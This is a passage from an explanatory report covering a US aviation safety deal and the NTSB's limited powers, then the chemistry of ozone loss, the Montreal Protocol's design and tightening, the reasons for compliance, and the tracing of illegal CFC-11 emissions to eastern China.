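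- The military could no longer switch off ADS-B Out on routine or proficiency flights, but special missions would keep an exemption.
- The FAA would review helicopter routes nationwide, and an independent panel would examine how the agency manages safety.

Congress had not passed the deal by 8 December, and some operators could get up to two more years to install the equipment, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). Lawmakers planned to put the deal in a year-end package, perhaps the government funding bill, the Associated Press reported in *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Even if the deal passes unchanged, the main deadline will fall almost seven years after the collision.

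The deal addresses this collision's causes unevenly. The route review directly targets the condition that put the two aircraft so close together. ADS-B In would have added a layer of defence. Homendy has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried it, though the board's formal finding is only that it could have let the airliner's crew act earlier. The board found that the helicopter's failure to broadcast did not contribute to this accident, because radar was tracking it and the airliner had no ADS-B In to receive the signal. Closing the military exemption, which received much of the attention, still makes sense for preventing future collisions, since a receiver works best when every aircraft nearby is transmitting.

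### What the board can do without the power to compel

The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. The FAA's file on the Portland crash fits that figure. Of the ten recommendations it lists, the board closed eight as acceptable, replaced one with a later recommendation and closed one as unacceptable.

But an adoption rate is a poor measure of how much changed or how soon. One of the eight was the recommendation on CRM, which the board closed in March 1980 because the FAA had sent out its bulletin. Airlines were still free to ignore the bulletin, and the training didn't become compulsory for some fifteen years. The recommendation that the FAA refused would have made airlines state in their manuals the fuel level at which a crew must stop delaying a landing. The FAA replied that its existing rules were adequate and that such accidents were uncommon.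 An average that gives a bulletin and a binding fuel limit the same weight will tend to make the system look more effective than it was, because recommendations that require little change are the easiest to accept.

After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing aircraft in Alaska, the board also pressed for ADS-B In receivers on smaller commercial passenger aircraft. In November 2024, about two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue any more ADS-B requirements. The measure would not have prevented the Washington crash, because it did not cover airliners like Flight 5342. But the refusal shows that the board could do little about a hazard it had identified when the regulator disagreed.

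The NTSB has influence mainly because people believe it. Congress did not need its approval for the ALERT Act, but when the NTSB publicly refused to endorse the first version, that version became hard to defend, and within a month the committees had a text the NTSB could accept. Its credibility did not settle the argument with the Pentagon over cost and secrecy, which took most of the year, and it cannot make an agency act before an accident.

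The victims' families also helped the board by travelling to the Capitol repeatedly to press for the bills. After the 2013 near miss, there were no bereaved families to press for change, and the controllers who wanted the route moved had to make their case inside the FAA.

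## How ozone loss was traced to its chemicals and the chemicals phased out

In 1974, scientists warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone. They based the warning on a chain of chemical reactions, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. Like the controllers at Reagan National, they could not point to anyone the danger had killed. Governments agreed to cut the chemicals in 1987, while scientists were still working out what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica.

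### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Sunlight constantly makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules. Natural reactions constantly destroy it, and chlorine speeds up the destruction.

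CFCs made good refrigerants and propellants because they react with almost nothing. They do not burn, poison people or dissolve in rain, so nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about a century. Air currents eventually carry it into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom:

CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

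The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then loses its oxygen to a passing single oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again, which makes it a catalyst. One chlorine atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere (a common estimate is 100,000), so a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can do noticeable damage.

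Most of the time, chlorine in the stratosphere is bound up in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). This kept ozone loss to a few per cent over most of the world. Bromine, which comes partly from the halons in fire extinguishers, forms less stable compounds, and each bromine atom destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom.

### Why the worst loss is over Antarctica

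Factories and consumers released most CFCs in the northern hemisphere, but the worst ozone loss is over Antarctica. CFCs last long enough for winds to spread them almost evenly around the globe, and Antarctica's cold makes the loss worse there.

In the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over the continent. The air inside cools below about −78°C, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere, where clouds are normally rare. The two harmless chlorine compounds react with each other on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

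HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up until sunlight returns in spring and splits it into chlorine atoms. Some of the cloud particles also carry nitric acid (HNO₃) down with them as they sink, which removes nitrogen that would otherwise help bind the chlorine again.

The low spring sun makes few single oxygen atoms, so the usual cycle would run slowly. A second cycle does not need them:

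ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

In a few weeks these reactions can destroy nearly all the ozone between about 14 and 20 kilometres up. The loss ends when the vortex breaks up and ozone-rich air flows in. The Arctic vortex is usually warmer and breaks up sooner, so Arctic losses are smaller and vary more from year to year.

Scientists measure ozone overhead in Dobson units. A hundred units is enough ozone to form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. The "hole" is the area with less than 220 units, as Kovac (2026) explains in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*.

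### From a forecast to a ban on spray cans

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock sailed to the Antarctic and found CFC-11 in the air all along the route. The amounts suggested that almost all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where it would end up. In *Nature* in June 1974, they concluded that only ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would break CFCs down, and that the chlorine this released would destroy ozone.

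*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how Molina and Rowland then held a press conference, warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a ban on CFCs in hairspray, deodorants and similar products. Manufacturers attacked the science, but the household products company SC Johnson then broke with them and advertised CFC-free sprays. Other companies followed, so most American sprays no longer contained CFCs when three federal agencies, including the FDA, banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also introduced bans.

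Spray cans were easy to ban because cheaper propellants were available and few people would suffer without them. In the United States they accounted for about half of all CFC use. World production fell for several years. But CFC use kept growing in car air conditioners and insulating foam, which release the same kind of chlorine as spray cans, and in cleaning electronic circuit boards. By the mid-1980s world production was back to about its 1974 level. In the fault tree, the ban had closed off one of several routes to the harm.

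Meanwhile, the forecasts became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. As laboratories remeasured the reaction rates, the academy revised its estimate to 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. Nobody had refuted the basic mechanism, but a government that wanted to wait could reasonably point out that the predicted damage had fallen by three-quarters in five years.

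The Vienna Convention of March 1985 suited that state of knowledge. It set broad aims but required no cuts, and it mentioned CFCs only in an annex listing substances that might affect the ozone layer. Negotiators had tried and failed to agree on binding controls. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide aerosol ban, the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, and each side was proposing roughly what it had already done at home. However, the conference asked for new talks aimed at adopting a protocol in 1987.

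### What the ozone hole did to the negotiations

Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley Bay. The October average had fallen from around 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. No model had predicted such a fall, and some evidence of it had gone unnoticed for years. Andersen and colleagues note that Japanese and British stations had recorded unusually low ozone in 1981, as had a NASA satellite in 1982, and that Japanese scientists had published a first report without realising its importance.

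Farman's team correctly blamed CFCs, but as Andersen and colleagues point out, they had no proof, and the reactions they proposed could not have destroyed so much ozone. By 1986 scientists had three main explanations for the loss. One was chlorine, helped by reactions on polar clouds, which Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that year. Another was that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below. The third was that a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone.

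Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station in the Antarctic spring of 1986. The team found unusually little nitrogen dioxide, which counted against the solar explanation, and unusually high levels of chlorine dioxide, which suggested that chlorine was active. The decisive test came a year later, when NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the vortex with an instrument that James Anderson of Harvard had built to measure chlorine monoxide. If chlorine was destroying the ozone, ozone should fall where chlorine monoxide rose. The relationship was weak on the early flights in August, but by mid-September ozone dropped almost everywhere that chlorine monoxide jumped. One of the flights with the clearest results took place on 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol. NASA announced preliminary results two weeks later.

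The hole therefore cannot have given the negotiators proof, and the scientific case at the talks rested on models of gradual, worldwide ozone loss. In April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare what those models predicted under different treaty limits. They agreed that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious losses even without counting the hole. People still often describe the treaty as a response to the hole, but Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, disagreed. The memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) gives Benedick's view that the discovery gave policymakers no clear signal, because scientists were far from sure that CFCs were involved or that the loss would spread beyond Antarctica.

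The timing partly supports Benedick, since governments had set the 1987 target before Farman's paper appeared. But they had failed to agree on any limits in 1985, then agreed on a large cut two and a half years later. Benedick accepted that the hole drew public attention and may have affected some participants. It had certainly changed the public debate. Farman gave confident press interviews, NASA's coloured satellite images showed people the hole, and in 1986, according to Andersen and colleagues, 79 European and American environmental groups called for a complete phase-out within ten years. The hole was also a good reason to doubt the reassuring forecasts of 1984, since the same models had failed to predict a loss of a third or more.

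The ozone hole probably made delay harder to defend, but it was not the scientific basis for the treaty or the reason for the size of the cut. The 50% figure was a compromise between an American proposal to eliminate nearly all CFCs and a European preference for little more than a freeze. Proof that chlorine had caused the hole mattered more in the next round of negotiations, when governments decided whether 50% was enough.

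### How the treaty counts chemicals

The Protocol that 24 countries and the European Commission signed in 1987 covered five CFCs and three halons. It limits how much of these substances a country makes and consumes, not what people use them for. Customs officers and a fairly small number of factories can supply those figures, whereas measuring leaks from every refrigerator would have been hopeless. The treaty defines consumption as

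consumption = production + imports − exports

A country's consumption is the amount it produces plus imports, minus exports and any amount it destroys by an approved method. A country that makes 9,000 tonnes, imports 2,000, exports 1,000 and destroys none consumes 10,000 tonnes, even if some of it is still in a warehouse. Production has its own limit, so a country cannot comply simply by making the same amount and exporting more.

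The treaty gives each chemical a weight, called its ozone-depletion potential, because a tonne of one chemical may do much more damage than a tonne of another. The weight is the ozone loss that a given mass of the chemical would cause, divided by the loss from the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have a weight of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8, CFC-115 has 0.6, and halon-1301 has 10. A country finds its total by multiplying the tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's weight and adding up the results.

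The limits apply to a group's weighted total, so each country can choose which chemicals to give up first. Suppose that in 1986 a country consumed 6,000 tonnes of CFC-12, mostly in refrigeration, and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, mostly for cleaning electronics. Its weighted total was 6,000 × 1.0 + 5,000 × 0.8 = 10,000. A 50% cut leaves it with 5,000, which it can reach in several ways:

| Choice | CFC-12 (tonnes) | CFC-113 (tonnes) | Weighted total |
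|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 baseline | 6,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Halve both | 3,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Give up CFC-113 first | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Give up mostly CFC-12 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If electronics companies can switch to cleaning with soap and water, the third row is probably the cheapest. The country gives up CFC-113, cuts CFC-12 by a sixth and keeps most of its refrigerators running while engineers look for a substitute. Neither governments nor the treaty's negotiators had to know in advance which uses would be easy to replace.

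Countries can make this trade only within a group. CFCs and halons have separate limits because halons are weighted so heavily that a country could otherwise avoid most of its CFC cuts. In the example, with a shared limit, giving up 500 tonnes of halon-1301 would count as 5,000 weighted tonnes and meet the whole CFC target.

The weights are approximate. They describe the damage a substance does over its full time in the atmosphere, so they understate the early effect of a chemical that acts quickly. They also depend on models, and scientists have revised the estimates since 1987. Approximate weights that governments have agreed on are more useful in a treaty than exact ones they keep renegotiating.

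### From a half to a complete phase-out

Even with perfect compliance, the 1987 cut would not have stopped chlorine from building up. The amount of a long-lived gas in the air changes each year by

emissions − (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

In the late 1980s the atmosphere held roughly 10 million tonnes of CFC-12. Because the gas has a lifetime of about 100 years, some 100,000 tonnes broke down each year, while people released more than 400,000. Even half those emissions would have been about twice the amount that broke down. Keeping the atmospheric total steady would have required cutting emissions by at least three-quarters.

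New evidence made this shortfall hard to accept. In March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists reported that chlorine from human-made chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. It also found that, after allowing for natural cycles, ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986 over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where most of the treaty's negotiators lived.

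The treaty already had a procedure for changing its limits. The parties can speed up the schedule for a listed substance by an "adjustment", which binds all of them without a new round of ratification. Adding a substance takes an "amendment", which each country must ratify. To advise on both, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) organised expert panels in 1988 on the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the economics. The parties tightened the limits at London in 1990 and again at Copenhagen in 1992. For CFCs in developed countries, the main steps changed as follows, with all cuts measured from 1986:

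| Agreement | Main limits on the original CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, complete phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, complete phase-out from 1996 |

In five years, governments went from planning to halve CFC use by the late 1990s to planning to end it before then. At Copenhagen, they also moved the halon phase-out forward to 1994. Both phase-outs allowed small exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had more time, with a 2010 deadline for CFCs.

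The parties also added chemicals to the list: carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and more CFCs in London, then the pesticide methyl bromide and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) in Copenhagen. Many companies had adopted HCFCs as substitutes for CFCs. HCFCs contain hydrogen, so most of each release breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22, for example, has an ozone-depletion weight of only 0.055, compared with 1 for CFC-11. Switching to HCFCs was sensible in the interim, but their growing use would have kept adding some chlorine to the stratosphere indefinitely.

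The next substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine but trap heat strongly, so the switch partly traded ozone loss for global warming. The parties responded in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down. The switch could have added more warming than it did, but Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting substances moved to fluorinated chemicals, with the remaining 85% eliminated through other technologies, better containment and giving up inessential products.

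### Evidence that the ozone layer is recovering

By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Levels of these substances in the atmosphere have fallen much more slowly. In the Antarctic stratosphere, they peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Much of the early decline came from methyl chloroform, which lasts only about five years in the air. The CFCs released in the 1970s and 1980s will take decades longer to disappear.

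The size of the hole in any one year is poor evidence of recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades, with ozone loss peaking at 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). Chlorine levels barely changed over the next year, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, which kept a larger area cold enough for the cloud reactions. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole, which averaged about 9.6 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

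These swings make a slow chemical trend hard to find. WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin 3* (2025) explains that changes in how air moves ozone around cause most of the year-to-year variation and can hide the long-term recovery. Greenhouse gases also cool the upper stratosphere, which slows some of the reactions that destroy ozone. An increase in ozone alone therefore does not show that the treaty caused it.

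In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues ran climate models many times to work out how falling levels of ozone-depleting substances should change ozone, month by month and at each altitude. They used other runs to estimate the changes that weather and greenhouse gases could each cause on their own. The chemicals have a distinctive pattern because they destroy ozone at particular heights and mainly in spring. The team then looked for this pattern in satellite measurements that began in 2005. By 2018 it was clear enough for them to attribute the recovery to the decline in the chemicals with 95% confidence.

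That is much better evidence of cause than anyone has for tamper-evident seals or cockpit training. The researchers had no untreated atmosphere for comparison, and their result depends on models representing natural variation correctly. But scientists had already used the same chemistry to predict where and when the ozone would return, and satellite measurements matched the prediction.

In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which production of the chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, two-thirds of the simulated ozone layer was gone, and low ozone was no longer confined to the poles. The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the assumed growth, and some governments would surely have acted on their own as the damage became obvious. But because CFCs last so long, those governments would have acted decades too late to prevent much of the damage.

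### When the ozone layer should recover

WMO and UNEP publish a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their policies in place. The executive summary of the next edition is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Newer dates will therefore soon replace those from 2022. In November 2026 NOAA still described the ozone layer as on track to recover later this century.

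One threat to that schedule is the way the treaty counts production. Since the London amendment, the formula has left out any chemical, such as carbon tetrachloride, that a factory uses up entirely as feedstock, meaning raw material for making something else. The exclusion seemed harmless because experts assumed that only about 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. They also expected feedstock use to shrink, but it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

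Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) now estimate that around 3.6% of production leaks. They calculate that continued leakage at this rate would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. The parties could prevent most of this delay by requiring the factories to leak less, without banning feedstock use.

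## Why governments and producers kept to the ozone phase-out

By 2009 every country had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and few have seriously broken it. In 1987 a government could have stayed out and gone on using cheap CFCs while other countries paid to protect the ozone layer they all shared. Economists call this free riding, and many of them thought it would defeat any worldwide agreement of this kind, according to Jehn, who reviews the treaty's record.

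*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes adherence to the ozone phase-out to a harm that was easy to explain, scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, benefits that exceeded costs for most countries, and limits on trade with countries outside the treaty. Because the treaty had all these advantages, its success alone cannot show which of them it needed. Countries and chemicals that lacked one of these advantages provide better evidence.

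### What the United States expected to gain

The United States pushed harder than any other large producer for deep cuts, and its own calculations gave it good reason to. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduces estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as the economist Scott Barrett reports them, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | With the treaty | United States acts alone |
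|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the country would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country had acted, so it had no reason to free ride.

But American cuts alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The forecasts put ozone loss by 2050 at 15.7% without controls, 10.4% if only the United States made cuts, and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, American cuts alone would have made almost no difference (a 49% loss instead of 50%), because emissions elsewhere would have kept growing. The forecast loss under the treaty was 1.2%.

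The dollar figures were less precise than they look. They rested on a forecast of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, so the total depended heavily on how officials valued the lives of people not yet born. The Reagan administration chose to treat generations equally, which DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, regards as essential to the economic case. Sunstein also gives rough worldwide figures, based on a Canadian study, in which the benefits up to 2060 are about five times the costs, far below 170 to one.

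The White House budget office doubted the case for aggressive controls, while the EPA wanted them. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then helped settle the argument by finding that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, whether it used the industry's cost estimates or the EPA's.

National self-interest explains less of what other governments did. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs. Many developing countries used few CFCs and expected to need more, and Sunstein suggests that those with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to fear from skin cancer. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* estimates that without the treaty, world CFC production would have tripled over fifty years. In its data, a country's production tended to rise until income reached about $16,000 a person in 1986 dollars, and most of the world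 was far below that level.

### DuPont and the price of substitutes

*The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (Stimson Center, 2024) reports that only about 15 companies made ozone-depleting substances. The American company DuPont was the largest. In the 1970s one of its executives told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". DuPont looked for substitutes anyway. It shelved the work around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. That year it also supported an international freeze. In early March 1988 it was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after an international panel had blamed human-made chlorine for the Antarctic ozone hole, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

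Sunstein considers DuPont's motives unclear but thinks public relations probably played a large part. CFCs made up only about 2% of the company's sales and were not especially profitable. American producers also probably expected to do better than foreign rivals in the market for replacements.

The market for new chemicals to replace CFCs depended on regulation. Andersen and colleagues report that in 1987 an EPA team of experts estimated that these chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Few customers would have paid the difference while CFCs were still on sale. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible in the agreement, and warned that CFC production would otherwise move to countries outside it. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret and were using the treaty to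 sell them.

Many users could afford the higher price. A household refrigerator held roughly 200 grams of refrigerant, worth about 35 cents at the top CFC price. At five times that price, the refrigerant would cost $1.75. Manufacturers also had to redesign compressors and find new lubricants, which cost far more, but nobody had to give up refrigeration.

The availability of substitutes therefore only partly explains the treaty's success. DuPont stopped its research into them when the threat of regulation receded and resumed it when the threat returned. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the main British producer, could have seen the same opportunity, but it resisted controls until after governments had signed the treaty. It then began to see money in replacements too, and Britain's position changed along with ICI's.

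### How far public alarm explains it

American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after the first warnings. Sunstein attributes this to how easy it is to picture skin cancer and to give up a spray can. In most European countries the public was fairly indifferent, and governments mostly settled for voluntary codes. The contrast suggests that public alarm mattered early on. The alarm also had a lasting commercial effect, because American companies that had already given up CFC sprays had less to lose from a treaty than their European competitors.

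In 1987 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used EPA data to name the largest American emitters of CFCs, among them IBM, General Motors and the US Air Force. Such campaigns can speed up a decision, but they are a poor explanation for decades of compliance, mostly with limits on chemicals that few voters had heard of.

### The terms for joining

Countries with weaker reasons of their own to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals needed further incentives, which the treaty's terms provided. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, gives much of the credit to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement.

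The main sanction was a ban on trade with countries that had not joined the treaty. A year after it took effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from these countries, and the 1990 amendment banned exports to them as well. Members later banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided this was impractical because customs officers could not tell whether a factory had cleaned a board with CFCs. Members could exempt a country that had not joined if it kept to the treaty's limits and reported its data.

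The treaty also would not take effect until at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A government could therefore commit to cuts without the risk of making them almost alone.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person got a ten-year grace period. India and China had argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of the world's CFCs. The grace period reflected that complaint but did not settle who would pay for the switch when the ten years ended.

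Governments created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning what a factory spends on switching beyond what it would have spent anyway. Richer members pay into the Fund. They initially promised $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did by 1992. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the Fund, and a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control it.

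The treaty's first response to members that fall behind is help. A committee of ten governments reviews the data, and countries often report their own failures to get assistance. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties backed financial aid but tied it to better reporting and limits on Russian exports, and Russia closed its CFC plants in 2000.

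### A game with five countries

Barrett argues that reluctant countries joined because the trade ban created a tipping point. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a five-country game to show how this works. The numbers in the game are points in a laboratory experiment, not estimates for CFCs.

Each country that cuts its emissions gives all five countries, including itself, 2 points. A country that refuses to cut keeps 5 points that cutting would have cost it. Free trade with each of the other four countries is worth 3 points, or 12 in total. If *k* other countries have joined and trade continues as before, the payoffs are:

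Join: 2(*k* + 1) + 12

Stay out: 5 + 2*k* + 12

Staying out is always worth 3 points more, so nobody joins and each country ends up with 17, although each would have had 22 if all had joined. Now suppose that members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders:

Join: 2(*k* + 1) + 3*k*

Stay out: 5 + 2*k* + 3(4 − *k*)

| Other countries that have joined | Join, normal trade | Stay out, normal trade | Join, trade ban | Stay out, trade ban |
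|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Under the ban, each new member raises the value of joining by 5 points and lowers the value of staying out by 1 point. Once three countries have joined, the other two do better by joining too. When all five are in, a country that left would drop from 22 points to 13, and the ban lowers nobody's score because no outsiders remain.

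Getting started is difficult because a country that joins alone gets 2 points instead of 17. An entry-into-force threshold removes that risk, because the agreement binds no one until enough countries join. Barrett and Dannenberg tested such a threshold with groups of five students in Germany. Without it, a single vote imposed the trade penalty on the whole group. With it, the penalty applied only if enough players voted for it, and those players then had to make the cut. When trade was worth 3 points, 19 of 20 groups in each version tried the penalty at least once. Four of the 19 failed to coordinate without the threshold, while almost all succeeded with it. When trade was worth only 1 point, all 20 groups tried the penalty without the threshold, but fewer than half succeeded. With the threshold, three-quarters tried it and succeeded.

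By the EPA's figures, the United States' own cuts were worth many times their cost, so it does not fit the game's assumptions. A country in that position would join the treaty regardless of what others did. This helps reconcile the cost-benefit explanation with Barrett's. Countries with strong reasons of their own to join could bring membership up to the treaty's threshold, and the trade ban could then push the remaining countries to join.

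There is some evidence that the trade restriction led countries to ratify the Protocol. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) used the dates when countries ratified to estimate how they influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg report its finding that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction. Dates are indirect evidence, though, and the Fund began paying for the switch during the same years. Many factories in developing countries also exported to member countries or belonged to multinational companies based there, so they might have switched even if their own governments had stayed out.

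### Trial and revision after 1987

Charles Sabel and David Victor put less weight on the original bargain. It required only a 50% cut, and in 1987 nobody knew how to replace CFCs in many of their uses. Their book *Fixing the Climate* describes the Protocol as an example of "experimentalist" governance, in which governments set a provisional goal, people close to the problem try different solutions, and everyone revises the plan as results come in.

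PlenaMata describes the people close to the problem as mostly engineers at companies that made or used CFCs. They tried alternatives, recorded the results and explained them to Technical Options Committees, each covering one field, such as refrigeration, solvents or aerosols. The committees included regulators, independent researchers and engineers from other companies.

These committees contributed to the treaty's expert panels. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, insisted that the panels publish their findings without political censorship. He also welcomed industry and military experts to the technology panel, especially from organisations that had promised to give up the chemicals. The panels set out options, left the decisions to governments, and assessed requests for exemptions. A use counted as essential only if it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning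 of society and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers qualified for years, until manufacturers had replacements.

In electronics, for example, companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards partly because military specifications required it. Once the armed forces dropped those specifications, manufacturers could switch to water-based cleaning or to soldering methods that left nothing to clean. A diplomat would have been unlikely to find that obstacle, which an engineer in the industry would have run into daily. To find such obstacles, the committees depended on the knowledge of people with a commercial stake, as the NTSB's party system does.

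Barrett's game fixes the saving from refusing to cut at 5 points, but in this account engineers kept finding cheaper ways to do without CFCs. If the saving falls below 2 points, each country gains by cutting even without a trade ban. Falling costs would explain why governments tightened the limits so quickly after 1987. But companies searched hard for substitutes because they faced a deadline, and DuPont's shelved research suggests they would have done little without one. The bargain probably mattered most for getting countries to join and companies to start looking, and the committees probably mattered most for how far and how fast the cuts then went.

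Methyl bromide, a pesticide, is a useful test because it came under the same treaty, with the same kind of committees. American farmers lobbied to keep it, especially for strawberries. They won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", a much looser standard than the one for other chemicals, and delayed the phase-out by several years. Jehn notes that research had already suggested farmers could replace it without such disruption. Nitrous oxide, which also destroys ozone and comes mainly from farming, is still outside the treaty. The institutions were much less effective against well-organised users backed by a powerful government than against producers with something new to sell.

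### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

The largest known breach came from factories that the treaty's reporting system could not detect, because an illegal factory does not appear in a government's production figures unless the government finds it. By 2010 reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero everywhere.

Scientists can check the reports against measurements of the air. They estimate annual CFC-11 emissions by adding the amount that breaks down in a year to that year's change in the atmospheric total.

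The atmosphere held about 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11, which has a lifetime of about 52 years, so about 100,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the total fell by 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 50,000 tonnes that year, mostly from old foam and equipment. A fall of only 35,000 tonnes would mean they had released 65,000.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. This implied that annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Old foam could not easily explain such a rise. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was probably in the north. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

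In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern mainland China. They used frequent measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 levels rose sharply when the wind came from certain directions. By running weather models backwards, they estimated that emissions there had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the source of the rest of the global rise because too few stations were near other possible sources.

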